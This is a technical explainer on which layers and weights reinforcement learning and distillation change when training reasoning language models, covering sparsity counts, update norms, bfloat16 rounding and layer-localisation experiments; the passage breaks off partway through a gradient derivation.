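# Where in a model's depth reinforcement learning and distillation for reasoning change the weights

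## Layers, weight differences and two ways to train a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It works through the problem in text, checks intermediate results and backs up when an approach fails. On a set of 2024 competition maths problems, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of thinking per problem. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model of the time, averaged 711 tokens per problem for its entire response. Both figures come from the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

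Developers usually produce this behaviour in an existing language model in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger model. Both methods change only the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and leave its architecture the same. Anyone who has the weights from before and after training can subtract one set from the other, layer by layer, to see what changed. Researchers have done this for many models, and some have concluded that the changes behind long reasoning are mainly in one band of layers, such as the middle third. Whether the weight differences support that conclusion depends on what a layer is, what each training method does to it, and how the change is measured.

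### The stack of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector of thousands of numbers and passes the vectors through its layers in order. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

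If training changes layer 5, the input to layer 20 changes too, so layer 20 can behave differently even if its own weights stay the same.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (usually abbreviated MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what it picks up from them, and the output matrix $W_O$ how the result enters the stream. The MLP then works on each token separately. In the notation of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), the version now in common use is

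$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x].$$

$W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ expand the vector to a greater width. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost alone and pushes large negative ones towards zero, $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the product back to the width of the stream. That makes seven matrices per layer. There are also normalisation weights, one per entry of the stream, which rescale the vector before each part. (Elhage and colleagues use "layer" for attention and MLP separately. The literature on weight updates mostly means the two together.)

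The seven matrices differ a lot in size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a stream 4,096 numbers wide and an MLP 14,336 wide. In each layer, the query and output matrices have 16.8 million weights each, the key and value matrices have 4.2 million each, and the three MLP matrices have 58.7 million each. The MLP holds about 81% of the layer's 218 million weights, so any statistic that pools the whole layer mostly reflects the MLP. Each layer also has about 8,000 normalisation weights.

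Models also differ in depth. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 has 61, and *LIMINAL* (2025) notes that most of them replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts (many smaller MLPs, only a few of which run for each token). Layer 20 is about 70% of the way up Qwen2.5-7B but a third of the way up DeepSeek-V3, so comparisons between models have to use relative depth.

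### Reinforcement learning with a checker

The standard example of training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Much stronger reasoning models now exist, but comparing weights requires the weights from before and after training, and both are public for this model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. The general approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the specific algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

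For each question the current model writes 16 answers. A program then scores them: it compares a maths answer with the known result or runs code against test cases, and it checks that the reasoning sits between the required tags. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how good the answer was relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

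Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, the rest score 0, and all 16 get the same format score. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight change makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal.

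GRPO limits each update in two ways. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights used to sample it, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range. It also adds a small penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point over the full 10,400 steps.

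During the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the answers grew steadily longer. The count of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. The reward depended only on the final answer and the tags, so this training gave the model no long chain of thought to copy. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model already contained a good deal of reasoning text.

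### Distillation from a stronger model

For the other route the usual examples are the R1-Distill models. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with DeepSeek-R1 and trained six smaller open models on them: four from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The procedure is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Given a question $q$ and the first part of R1's response, the smaller model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make R1's actual token more likely. Over a whole response $y$ it minimises

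$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times and stopped there, with no reinforcement learning stage afterwards.

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on one 7-billion-parameter model with maths questions from the same collection. In their account, GRPO trains the model on text it writes itself, and the weight change depends on how the reward functions score that text, whereas SFT trains it on text from R1, and the weight change depends only on how well the model predicts that text.

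R1-Zero and the R1-Distill models are convenient to compare, but they don't make a well-controlled comparison. R1-Zero is almost ten times as large as even the largest distilled model, and its architecture is different. DeepSeek also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of $3\times10^{-6}$ for R1-Zero and initial rates between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ for the distilled models. A closer comparison is between two models that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. The reinforcement learning version reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the distilled one 72.6%. Their initial learning rates still differ thirtyfold, so a larger weight change in the distilled model could partly reflect larger steps.

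DeepSeek-R1 would be a worse example than R1-Zero because its training alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. Subtracting the base weights from the final ones gives the sum of the changes from all those stages.

The choice of starting model matters just as much. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses several published reinforcement learning models that began as distilled ones, including DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. That starting model already reasoned at length, so the difference between the two models' weights shows what further reinforcement learning did to a reasoning model, but it cannot show where the long reasoning came from.

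### Three ways to measure a weight update

The weight update is the trained model's weights minus the starting model's weights, $\Delta W = W_{\text{trained}} - W_{\text{start}}$, for the whole model or for one matrix. Researchers summarise it for each layer in three main ways.

The simplest way to compare a model's weights before and after training is to count how many changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define update sparsity as the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, so high sparsity means that few weights changed. They found high sparsity after reinforcement learning and low sparsity after SFT. Any such count needs a rule for when two values are the same, because models store rounded numbers, and the rule varies between studies.

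Counting ignores how far a weight moved. The update norm (strictly, the Frobenius norm) takes this into account:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \Big(\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The norm of the weight difference also grows with the size of the matrix. If every weight in Llama 3 8B changed by the same amount, the norm of the change in each MLP matrix would be 3.7 times that in a key matrix, because the MLP matrix has 14 times as many weights. Rajani and colleagues therefore normalise the norm before comparing matrices.

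The remaining measure, stable rank, describes the structure of the change. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and the rank is the number that are not zero. Rank can mislead because it counts weak patterns the same as strong ones. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. An update with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has rank 100 but a stable rank of about 2.

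These measures can rank two layers in opposite orders. Suppose each layer is a single 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix. In layer A, 1% of the weights change by 0.1 and the rest don't change. In layer B, every weight changes by 0.001.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000,000 (100%) |
| Update sparsity | 99% | 0% |
| Update norm | $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$ | $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001^2} = 1$ |

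Layer B had a hundred times as many changed weights as layer A, but the norm of the change was ten times larger in layer A. Heat maps of the two measures would both be accurate, but each would show a different layer as the more changed.

An update's sparsity and norm don't determine its rank. If the 10,000 changed weights in layer A fill ten complete rows and all increase by 0.1, the update has rank 1. If the same 10,000 changes are scattered at random, the rank will almost certainly be close to the maximum of 1,000, though the sparsity and norm are the same. Layer B's update has rank 1 if all the weights move in the same direction and close to full rank if the signs are random. Sparsity and low rank are therefore separate properties, as Mukherjee and colleagues also point out.

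### Four meanings of "where"

Even a perfect measurement of the weight update does not settle what it means to say that reasoning is "in" some layers. That phrase covers at least four questions, which need different experiments.

Subtracting a model's weights before training from its weights after training shows which layers changed, subject to the caveats about measures above. This kind of evidence is plentiful because collecting it doesn't require running the model. However, it doesn't directly measure behaviour, and a large change in the weights may affect what the model writes less than a small one does.

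**Which layers' changes suffice?** Here the experimenter adds the update for some layers only to the starting model and tests whether the behaviour appears. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) does this with a window that slides up the stack of an 8-billion-parameter model, and locates the reasoning-related updates mainly in the middle-layer MLPs. Sufficiency can come apart sharply from the amount of change. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, compared two 64-layer coding models that had gone through reinforcement learning with looser and stricter tests. The weight difference between them was almost uniform from layer 2 to layer 63. Yet swapping only layers 16 to 47 carried over essentially the whole difference in how often their programs ran out of time or memory. (Both models reason at length, so the result concerns a coding habit and does not locate long reasoning.)

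Researchers can also freeze most of the model and train only one band of layers. This tests the weaker claim that changes in that band could produce the behaviour. An ordinary training run, which can alter every layer, might still produce it through changes elsewhere.

**Which changes are necessary?** The reverse experiment restores the starting weights in some layers of the fully trained model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. *Learning to Foresee* applies this test to the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. A band's changes can be sufficient but not necessary, if another band's changes also produce long reasoning alone, or necessary but not sufficient, if long reasoning needs the changes in both bands. Ideally, a claim that long reasoning is located in one band would be supported by both tests and by a comparison with other bands of the same size, since a wide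 enough band will pass a sufficiency test almost anywhere in the model.

Researchers find out which layers a computation uses by removing a layer, or by reading and altering the activations (the vectors that pass through the model as it runs). These methods examine the finished model and don't involve its starting weights. A layer that helps to represent numbers may be essential for a maths problem even if training never changed it. Deleting that layer would ruin the answer, although restoring its old weights would have no effect. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) separates the layers a model uses from the layers training changes, in models that work with images. It first locates the layers that carry vision and reasoning functions, then examines how the updates are distributed across them.

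The distinction between the layers that training changes and the layers that a model uses may matter especially for long reasoning, because training might not build the behaviour from scratch. Rajani and colleagues cite work that found "aha moments", in which a model stops and reconsiders, in base models before any reinforcement learning. To the extent that training only makes an existing behaviour more frequent, the weights it changes could be in quite different layers from the ones that do the checking and backtracking.

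## Counting the changed weights in released models

Counting changed weights is the easiest way to look for the layers that training affected. In the best-known counts, reinforcement learning appeared to change only a small part of a model and SFT nearly all of it. In newer reasoning models, reinforcement learning also changed fewer weights than SFT, but several of the runs still changed more than half of them. Many weights that look unchanged did move during training, but by too little to show up in the stored format, so the count for any one layer is hard to interpret.

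### The first counts

Mukherjee and colleagues downloaded models from Hugging Face and compared each trained model with its starting model. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged in the ten pairs in their main table. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86.0%. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in three other pairs: two Llama models from the Tulu 3 series, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

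"Reinforcement learning" is a broad label here. Six of the ten models learned from human or automated preferences with methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on existing pairs of better and worse answers, without fresh samples or a checker. Only R1-Zero is a standard example of long chain-of-thought reasoning, so the range mostly describes other kinds of training.

A plot of sparsity by layer and type of matrix covers two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, which samples answers from the current model and rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. Sparsity was similar in nearly all layers and matrices. The exception was the normalisation weights, which training hardly changed.

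Mukherjee and colleagues infer that recovering the trained model's behaviour requires updating every layer, though only some of the weights in each. The plot shows only that training changed every layer, and the behaviour may not depend on all of those changes. The plot also includes neither R1-Zero nor any distilled model, so applying it to long reasoning means extrapolating from two models of a different kind.

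The share of unchanged weights also depends on how long training lasts. Across 21 checkpoints of the PRIME run, it fell at first and then levelled off near 80%. About 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and still kept 86% of its weights unchanged, so Mukherjee and colleagues conjectured that additional steps affect this share mainly early in a run. Longer runs on smaller models, discussed below, make that conjecture doubtful.

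### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a subnetwork, and they tested whether training it alone would be enough. After a full run, they repeated the training from the same starting model with the same data and settings, but set the gradient (the direction in which training pushes each weight) to zero for every weight outside the subnetwork. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The gain was largest on the hardest problems, where the restricted run scored 45.5% and the full run 40.3%. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the full run.

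The restricted and full runs also ended with similar weights. With the usual tolerance, 90.5% of the weights matched for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO, and with a tolerance of 0.0001 all of them did. These percentages overstate the agreement because they include the weights outside the subnetwork, which neither run changed. If the new runs left about as many weights unchanged as the released PRIME and DPO models (77.0% and 81.4%), then only about 59% and 68% of the weights inside the subnetwork matched at the usual tolerance. The looser tolerance is ten times the one that defined the subnetwork, and many weights in the starting model would probably match the fully trained model within it even before training.

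Success with a subset of the weights also doesn't show that the subset is special. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained a random 74% of the weights in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's matrices and froze the rest. After 500 steps, this model averaged 56.9 on four maths benchmarks, against 58.6 for full training. A random 74% is far more than the PRIME subnetwork, so this doesn't refute the retraining result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can still work with many weights frozen. Neither experiment tests a band of layers, because both masks span the whole depth of the model.

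Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether different runs change the same weights. They trained two DPO models from one starting model with the same data and different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If each run had changed a random selection, 36.7% of the weights that changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60.5%.

A DPO run and the PRIME model were also compared, which differed in seed, data and algorithm. Of the weights that DPO changed, PRIME also changed 59.1%, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Of the weights that PRIME changed, DPO also changed 33.2%, compared with 12.9% expected by chance.

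Both runs in the seed experiment left 63.3% of the weights unchanged. The released model was trained from the same starting model with the same algorithm, DPO, but 81.4% of its weights were unchanged. Other details of the training recipe can therefore change the count by about 18 percentage points.

### A stricter test of equality

Most released models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight, but a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 doesn't account for this. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of about 134 representable steps, yet the two values are equal within the fixed tolerance. By the same arithmetic, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart for any weight smaller than about 0.002, so the tolerance can hide real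 changes in all of those weights.

In their appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues show how much the tolerance matters by repeating the counts for many of their models with tolerances down to 0.00000001, which is practically an exact comparison.

| Trained model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B-KTO | KTO (preferences) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
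| Tulu 3 70B | DPO (preferences) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO (preferences) | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO (maths) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME (maths and code) | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO (maths) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

With the stricter tolerance, sparsity falls by 24 percentage points for the model that ranks highest in the main table and by 28 for Math-Shepherd, but hardly changes for DeepSeekMath and PRIME. The choice of tolerance therefore affects the ranking of the models as well as their sparsity figures, and it could also affect a ranking of layers. The appendix has no stricter count for R1-Zero, so its 86% may be too high by an unknown amount. The appendix also lists Mistral-ORPO-alpha at 53.2%, which is well outside the headline range even with the loose tolerance.

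Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger. Since neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by at least 0.39%, this amounts to exact equality. They applied this test to a newer set of models, nearly all of them trained on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

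| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO, maths | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO, code | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO, mixed problems | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
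| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO, maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B, SFT version | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B, RL version | GRPO, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO, maths | 91.7% |

These counts are lower than the earlier ones partly because of the new rule and partly because the models are different. SFT still changes far more weights than reinforcement learning. In the UniReason pair, SFT changed 81% of the weights and reinforcement learning 32%. This is the cleanest comparison because both versions started from the same base model and reached similar maths performance.

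The 1.5-billion-parameter models all descend from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 changed 97.2% of its weights. Reinforcement learning on the distilled model then changed 46.2% of the weights in DeepScaleR and 61.6% in ProRL, including many that distillation had already changed. ProRL trained for more than 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues counted the changed weights in five models trained with reinforcement learning from the same distilled model, and in three of them more than half had changed. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always confine its changes to a small subnetwork.

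R1-Zero and ProRL both trained for thousands of steps, but 86% of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged, compared with 38% of ProRL's. The runs differ in model size, learning rate, data and the rule for counting a weight as unchanged, so this comparison can't show what caused the gap. Model size probably matters, since Mukherjee and colleagues saw higher sparsity in larger models of the same family, and the 30-billion-parameter model has the highest sparsity in the table above.

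The SFT counts have a different problem, which is that they are too close to 100%. After SFT, only 0.6% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base were unchanged. Each of its 36 layers holds more than 2% of the weights, so SFT must have changed most of the weights in every layer. When almost every weight has changed, a count can't distinguish a layer that moved a lot from one that barely moved, so this method shows almost nothing about how the changes in distilled models vary with depth.

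### What rounding hides

Bfloat16 has 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ (about 0.0156) and $2^{-5}$ (about 0.0313), where the stored values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. The stored value changes only when the true value passes the midpoint between it and the next stored value, which is about 0.00006 from either one.

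A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is around 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimiser, scales its updates so that a weight seldom moves much more than the learning rate in one step. One such step is far too small to change a weight near 0.02 stored in bfloat16. Training normally keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small updates accumulate, and rounds that copy to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. If every update has the same sign, the bfloat16 value changes after roughly the following number of steps.

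| Size of the weight | Gap between stored values | Steps of 0.000001 before the stored value moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 244 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 3,906 |

The direction of the updates usually varies. If it were random at each step, the typical distance after $n$ steps would grow only as $\sqrt{n}$, and a weight near 0.02 would need around 3,700 steps to move the same 0.00006. This calculation is simplified, but it shows that a weight can receive an update at every step of a long run and still end with the stored value it started with.

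Direct measurements of individual training steps agree with this. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values did not change. They estimate that the magnitudes of the weights and the learning rate alone would keep 95% to 98% of the stored values from changing in a given step.

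Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during a GRPO run. An average step changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.61% of the bfloat16 ones. When they rounded the same weights to other formats, 2.4% changed in FP16, which has more fraction bits than bfloat16, and 0.07% changed in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format. Four other training set-ups, including one for multi-step agent tasks, gave almost the same bfloat16 figure.

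They also counted changed weights in larger models, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. At every step, at least 98% of the stored weights stayed the same. In the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the figure rose to at least 99.5% within a few steps. These counts cover one step at a time, so they give little indication of how many weights will differ by the end of a run and are not comparable with the 86% for R1-Zero.

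The per-step counts show that reinforcement learning spreads its visible changes thinly over nearly the whole network, with no sign of skipping entire layers. In the 30-billion-parameter model, about 94% or more of the separate weight matrices and vectors had at least one changed value at every step. Over ten steps, only 0.46% of the expert matrices went without any change, even though the model is a mixture of experts and few tokens reach some of them.

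If rounding hides most of the updates, larger updates or finer storage should reveal them, and both do. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, although they give no counts. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are in 32-bit format, with no improvement in task performance. The comparison by Hu and colleagues is stronger evidence for the role of the format, because it counts the weights changed by the same training step in both a coarser and a finer format.

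Zhu and colleagues think precision is only part of the explanation. Since the 32-bit copy accumulates small updates, any weight that training pushes steadily in one direction will eventually cross a rounding boundary. In their view, the weights that never cross lie in regions that a given model's training consistently changes very little. Miahi and Belilovsky place more emphasis on the learning rate and the number format. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Miahi and Belilovsky explain why so few stored values change in one step, while Zhu and colleagues address which ones have changed after many.

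Learning rates also complicate the comparison with distillation. At 0.00002, the lowest initial rate DeepSeek used for its distilled models, a weight near 0.02 needs only three or four steps in one direction before its stored value changes, and at the highest rate one step is enough. Some of the gap between the two methods' counts of changed weights must therefore come from step size. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how closely the training text resembles what the model would write itself.

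A layer's count therefore depends partly on how large its weights already were. Suppose two layers receive identical updates of 0.000001 per step, always in the same direction, and the weights are all near 0.01 in one layer and near 0.04 in the other. After 60 steps, every stored weight in the first layer has changed and none in the second has, even though both layers have moved equally far. This is an inference from the arithmetic of the format, and the effect would be less extreme in real layers, which have a wide mix of weight sizes. Zhu and colleagues do find, however, that the weights with visible changes coincide with the smallest weights more often than chance would predict. Comparing layers by these counts would require correcting for the sizes of the starting weights, or counting changes in the 32-bit copy, which developers rarely publish.

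The same arithmetic may explain why the normalisation weights stood out in the plot by Mukherjee and colleagues. These weights usually start pretraining at 1, and most entries of the large matrices are far smaller. A weight of 1.5 would need thousands of steps in the same direction before its stored value changed (last row of the table). Training could therefore have applied updates to the normalisation weights as large as those to the other weights without changing their stored values in the released model.

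### Which positions change, and at what depth

The positions of the changed weights might form a pattern even if the total is partly an artefact. Zhu and colleagues looked for a pattern in five models that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and went through reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In block 13, near the middle of the model's 28 layers, they computed the Jaccard index for each pair of models, which is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one.

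The average index for the query matrix was 0.580, compared with 0.430 expected from independent random changes. The other six matrices in the block had indices between 0.552 and 0.597, with chance levels between 0.373 and 0.467. If two runs each change a share $p$ of the weights at random, the expected index is $p/(2-p)$, so a chance level of 0.430 means that each run changed about 60% of the query weights. At an index of 0.580, about 73% of the query weights changed in one run also changed in the other, modestly more than the 60% expected by chance.

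The changes in this block also form stripes. In the query, key and value matrices, some rows have many changed weights in most of the runs, while other rows have few. In the output matrix, the stripes run along columns. Each of these rows and columns corresponds to one dimension inside an attention head (an attention layer is divided into heads that work in parallel). In a further training run, Zhu and colleagues compared the stripes after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates. The total number of changed weights grew, but the stripes stayed in the same places. They found similar stripes in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion.

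Evidence from other depths suggests that block 13 isn't exceptional. Stripes also appear in the output matrix of layer 16 in a 7-billion-parameter model and in the key matrix of layer 11 in an 8-billion-parameter model, both trained for tasks that take many steps. In the widest check, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice in the ordinary way. They also trained it after rearranging the attention weights of layers 20 and 25 without changing what the model computes. Overlap with the original run dropped to chance in the two rearranged layers and stayed high in all the others.

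They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the visible changes appear. The experiment broadly supports this, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Rearranging a layer moves its small weights to new positions. If small weights are the most likely to show a change, two runs from the same starting model will tend to show changes in the same positions whatever they are learning, and this overlap will disappear once the small weights are moved.

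Data from Hu and colleagues also fit this reading. By the tenth step of their run, more than 70% of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had already changed at an earlier step, although all the earlier steps together could have changed only around 7% of the weights. Most of the visible changes occur in a minority of weights, as one would expect if small weights keep crossing their closely spaced rounding boundaries. Hu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the same pattern could appear if training persistently pushed on particular weights.

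Under either explanation, agreement between runs can't show where in the model reasoning happens, because it occurs in every unaltered layer that Zhu and colleagues checked, and even between runs on quite different tasks.

### Counts before and after mid-training

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares two stages of training carried out by the same team. In the first, called mid-training, a finished base model continues to learn from ordinary text prediction on better-selected data. The team used about 27 billion tokens of web text, maths, code, science and chat, including datasets of worked reasoning. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The weight analysis covers Granite-3.3, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer from IBM, and Nemotron-H, a hybrid of the same size that replaces most of the attention layers with Mamba layers, which also carry information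 between tokens.

Mid-training works more like distillation than like reinforcement learning, and in Granite it was the stage that produced long reasoning. On a sample of MATH500 problems, the median response grew from 120 tokens in the base model to 2,254 after mid-training. Reinforcement learning then shortened the median to 1,700 and raised the pass rate from 75.5% to 79.5%.

Runwal and colleagues count a weight as changed if it moved by at least 1% of its starting value. By this rule, mid-training changed more than 90% of Granite's weights, and reinforcement learning changed about 4% to 5%. The rule makes reinforcement learning look sparser than it is, because neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by only 0.39% to 0.78%, so a weight that moves to the next value isn't counted. With a threshold of 0.1%, which catches every change in a bfloat16 model, reinforcement learning changed 17.7% of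 the weights instead of 5.0%, and mid-training changed 97.9%.

A relative threshold also makes the count depend on the size of the weights, because the same movement is a larger percentage of a small weight than of a large one. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed 5.7% of the value weights and 5.6% of the output weights in Granite, but 4.4% of the query weights. They suggest that reinforcement learning preferentially adjusts how the model reads from and writes to the residual stream. The differences are small, though, and could also arise because typical weight sizes differ between those matrices.

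Few of the normalisation weights again counted as changed. Reinforcement learning changed 1.2% of them in Granite and 0.1% in Nemotron-H. Mid-training changed only 11.9% of Granite's normalisation weights, compared with about 98% of the weights in its MLP matrices. Normalisation weights are large, so they have to move further to pass a 1% threshold. The low counts here, like the exception in the earlier plot, therefore don't show that training left these weights unchanged.

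*PRISM* counts changed weights by type of matrix, combining all layers. For individual layers, it reports the norm of the change relative to the norm of the starting weights. Mid-training changed all the layers, some more than others, and the changes from reinforcement learning were hundreds of times smaller throughout the model. The changes in Nemotron-H follow a repeating pattern because its Mamba, attention and MLP layers alternate, and each type changes by a different amount. Neither model has most of its change in one band of layers.

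The share of weights that reinforcement learning changed in Granite, under the 1% rule, grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5% or 6% at step 960. Most of the movement measured by the norm happened in the first 200 to 400 steps, so weights kept crossing the threshold after the model had nearly stopped moving away from its starting point. How concentrated the changes appear therefore depends on when in the run the weights are counted.

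Models with similar shares of changed weights can also perform very differently on reasoning benchmarks. Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, without mid-training. In Granite, this left 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 95.9% when it started from the mid-trained model. For every type of attention and MLP matrix, the two shares of changed weights were within two percentage points of each other. Yet only the mid-trained models became strong reasoners.

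## Why reinforcement learning and distillation change weights differently

A common explanation for the gap in changed weights is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and a model should need less change to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. The mathematics of the gradient gives this explanation some support, but 2026 experiments that vary the text and the learning rate separately suggest that the learning rate matters more. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the changes to be concentrated in one band of layers.

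### Gradients on the model's own text and on a teacher's

The gradient of a token's log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$, is the direction in weight space that makes token $a$ more likely. If the model itself samples the tokens, this gradient averages to zero. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, use this identity in their derivation:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

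The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs always add up to 1, so training on an unselected sample of its own text doesn't change the weights on average. Reinforcement learning multiplies each sample's gradient by a reward or advantage. If the reward were constant, the average gradient would still be zero. Only the part of the gradient that is correlated with the reward moves the weights on average, and the rest is noise.

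A teacher picks tokens with different probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the gradient of the distillation loss as

$$\sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v) - \pi_T(v)\big)\,\nabla_\theta z_v,$$

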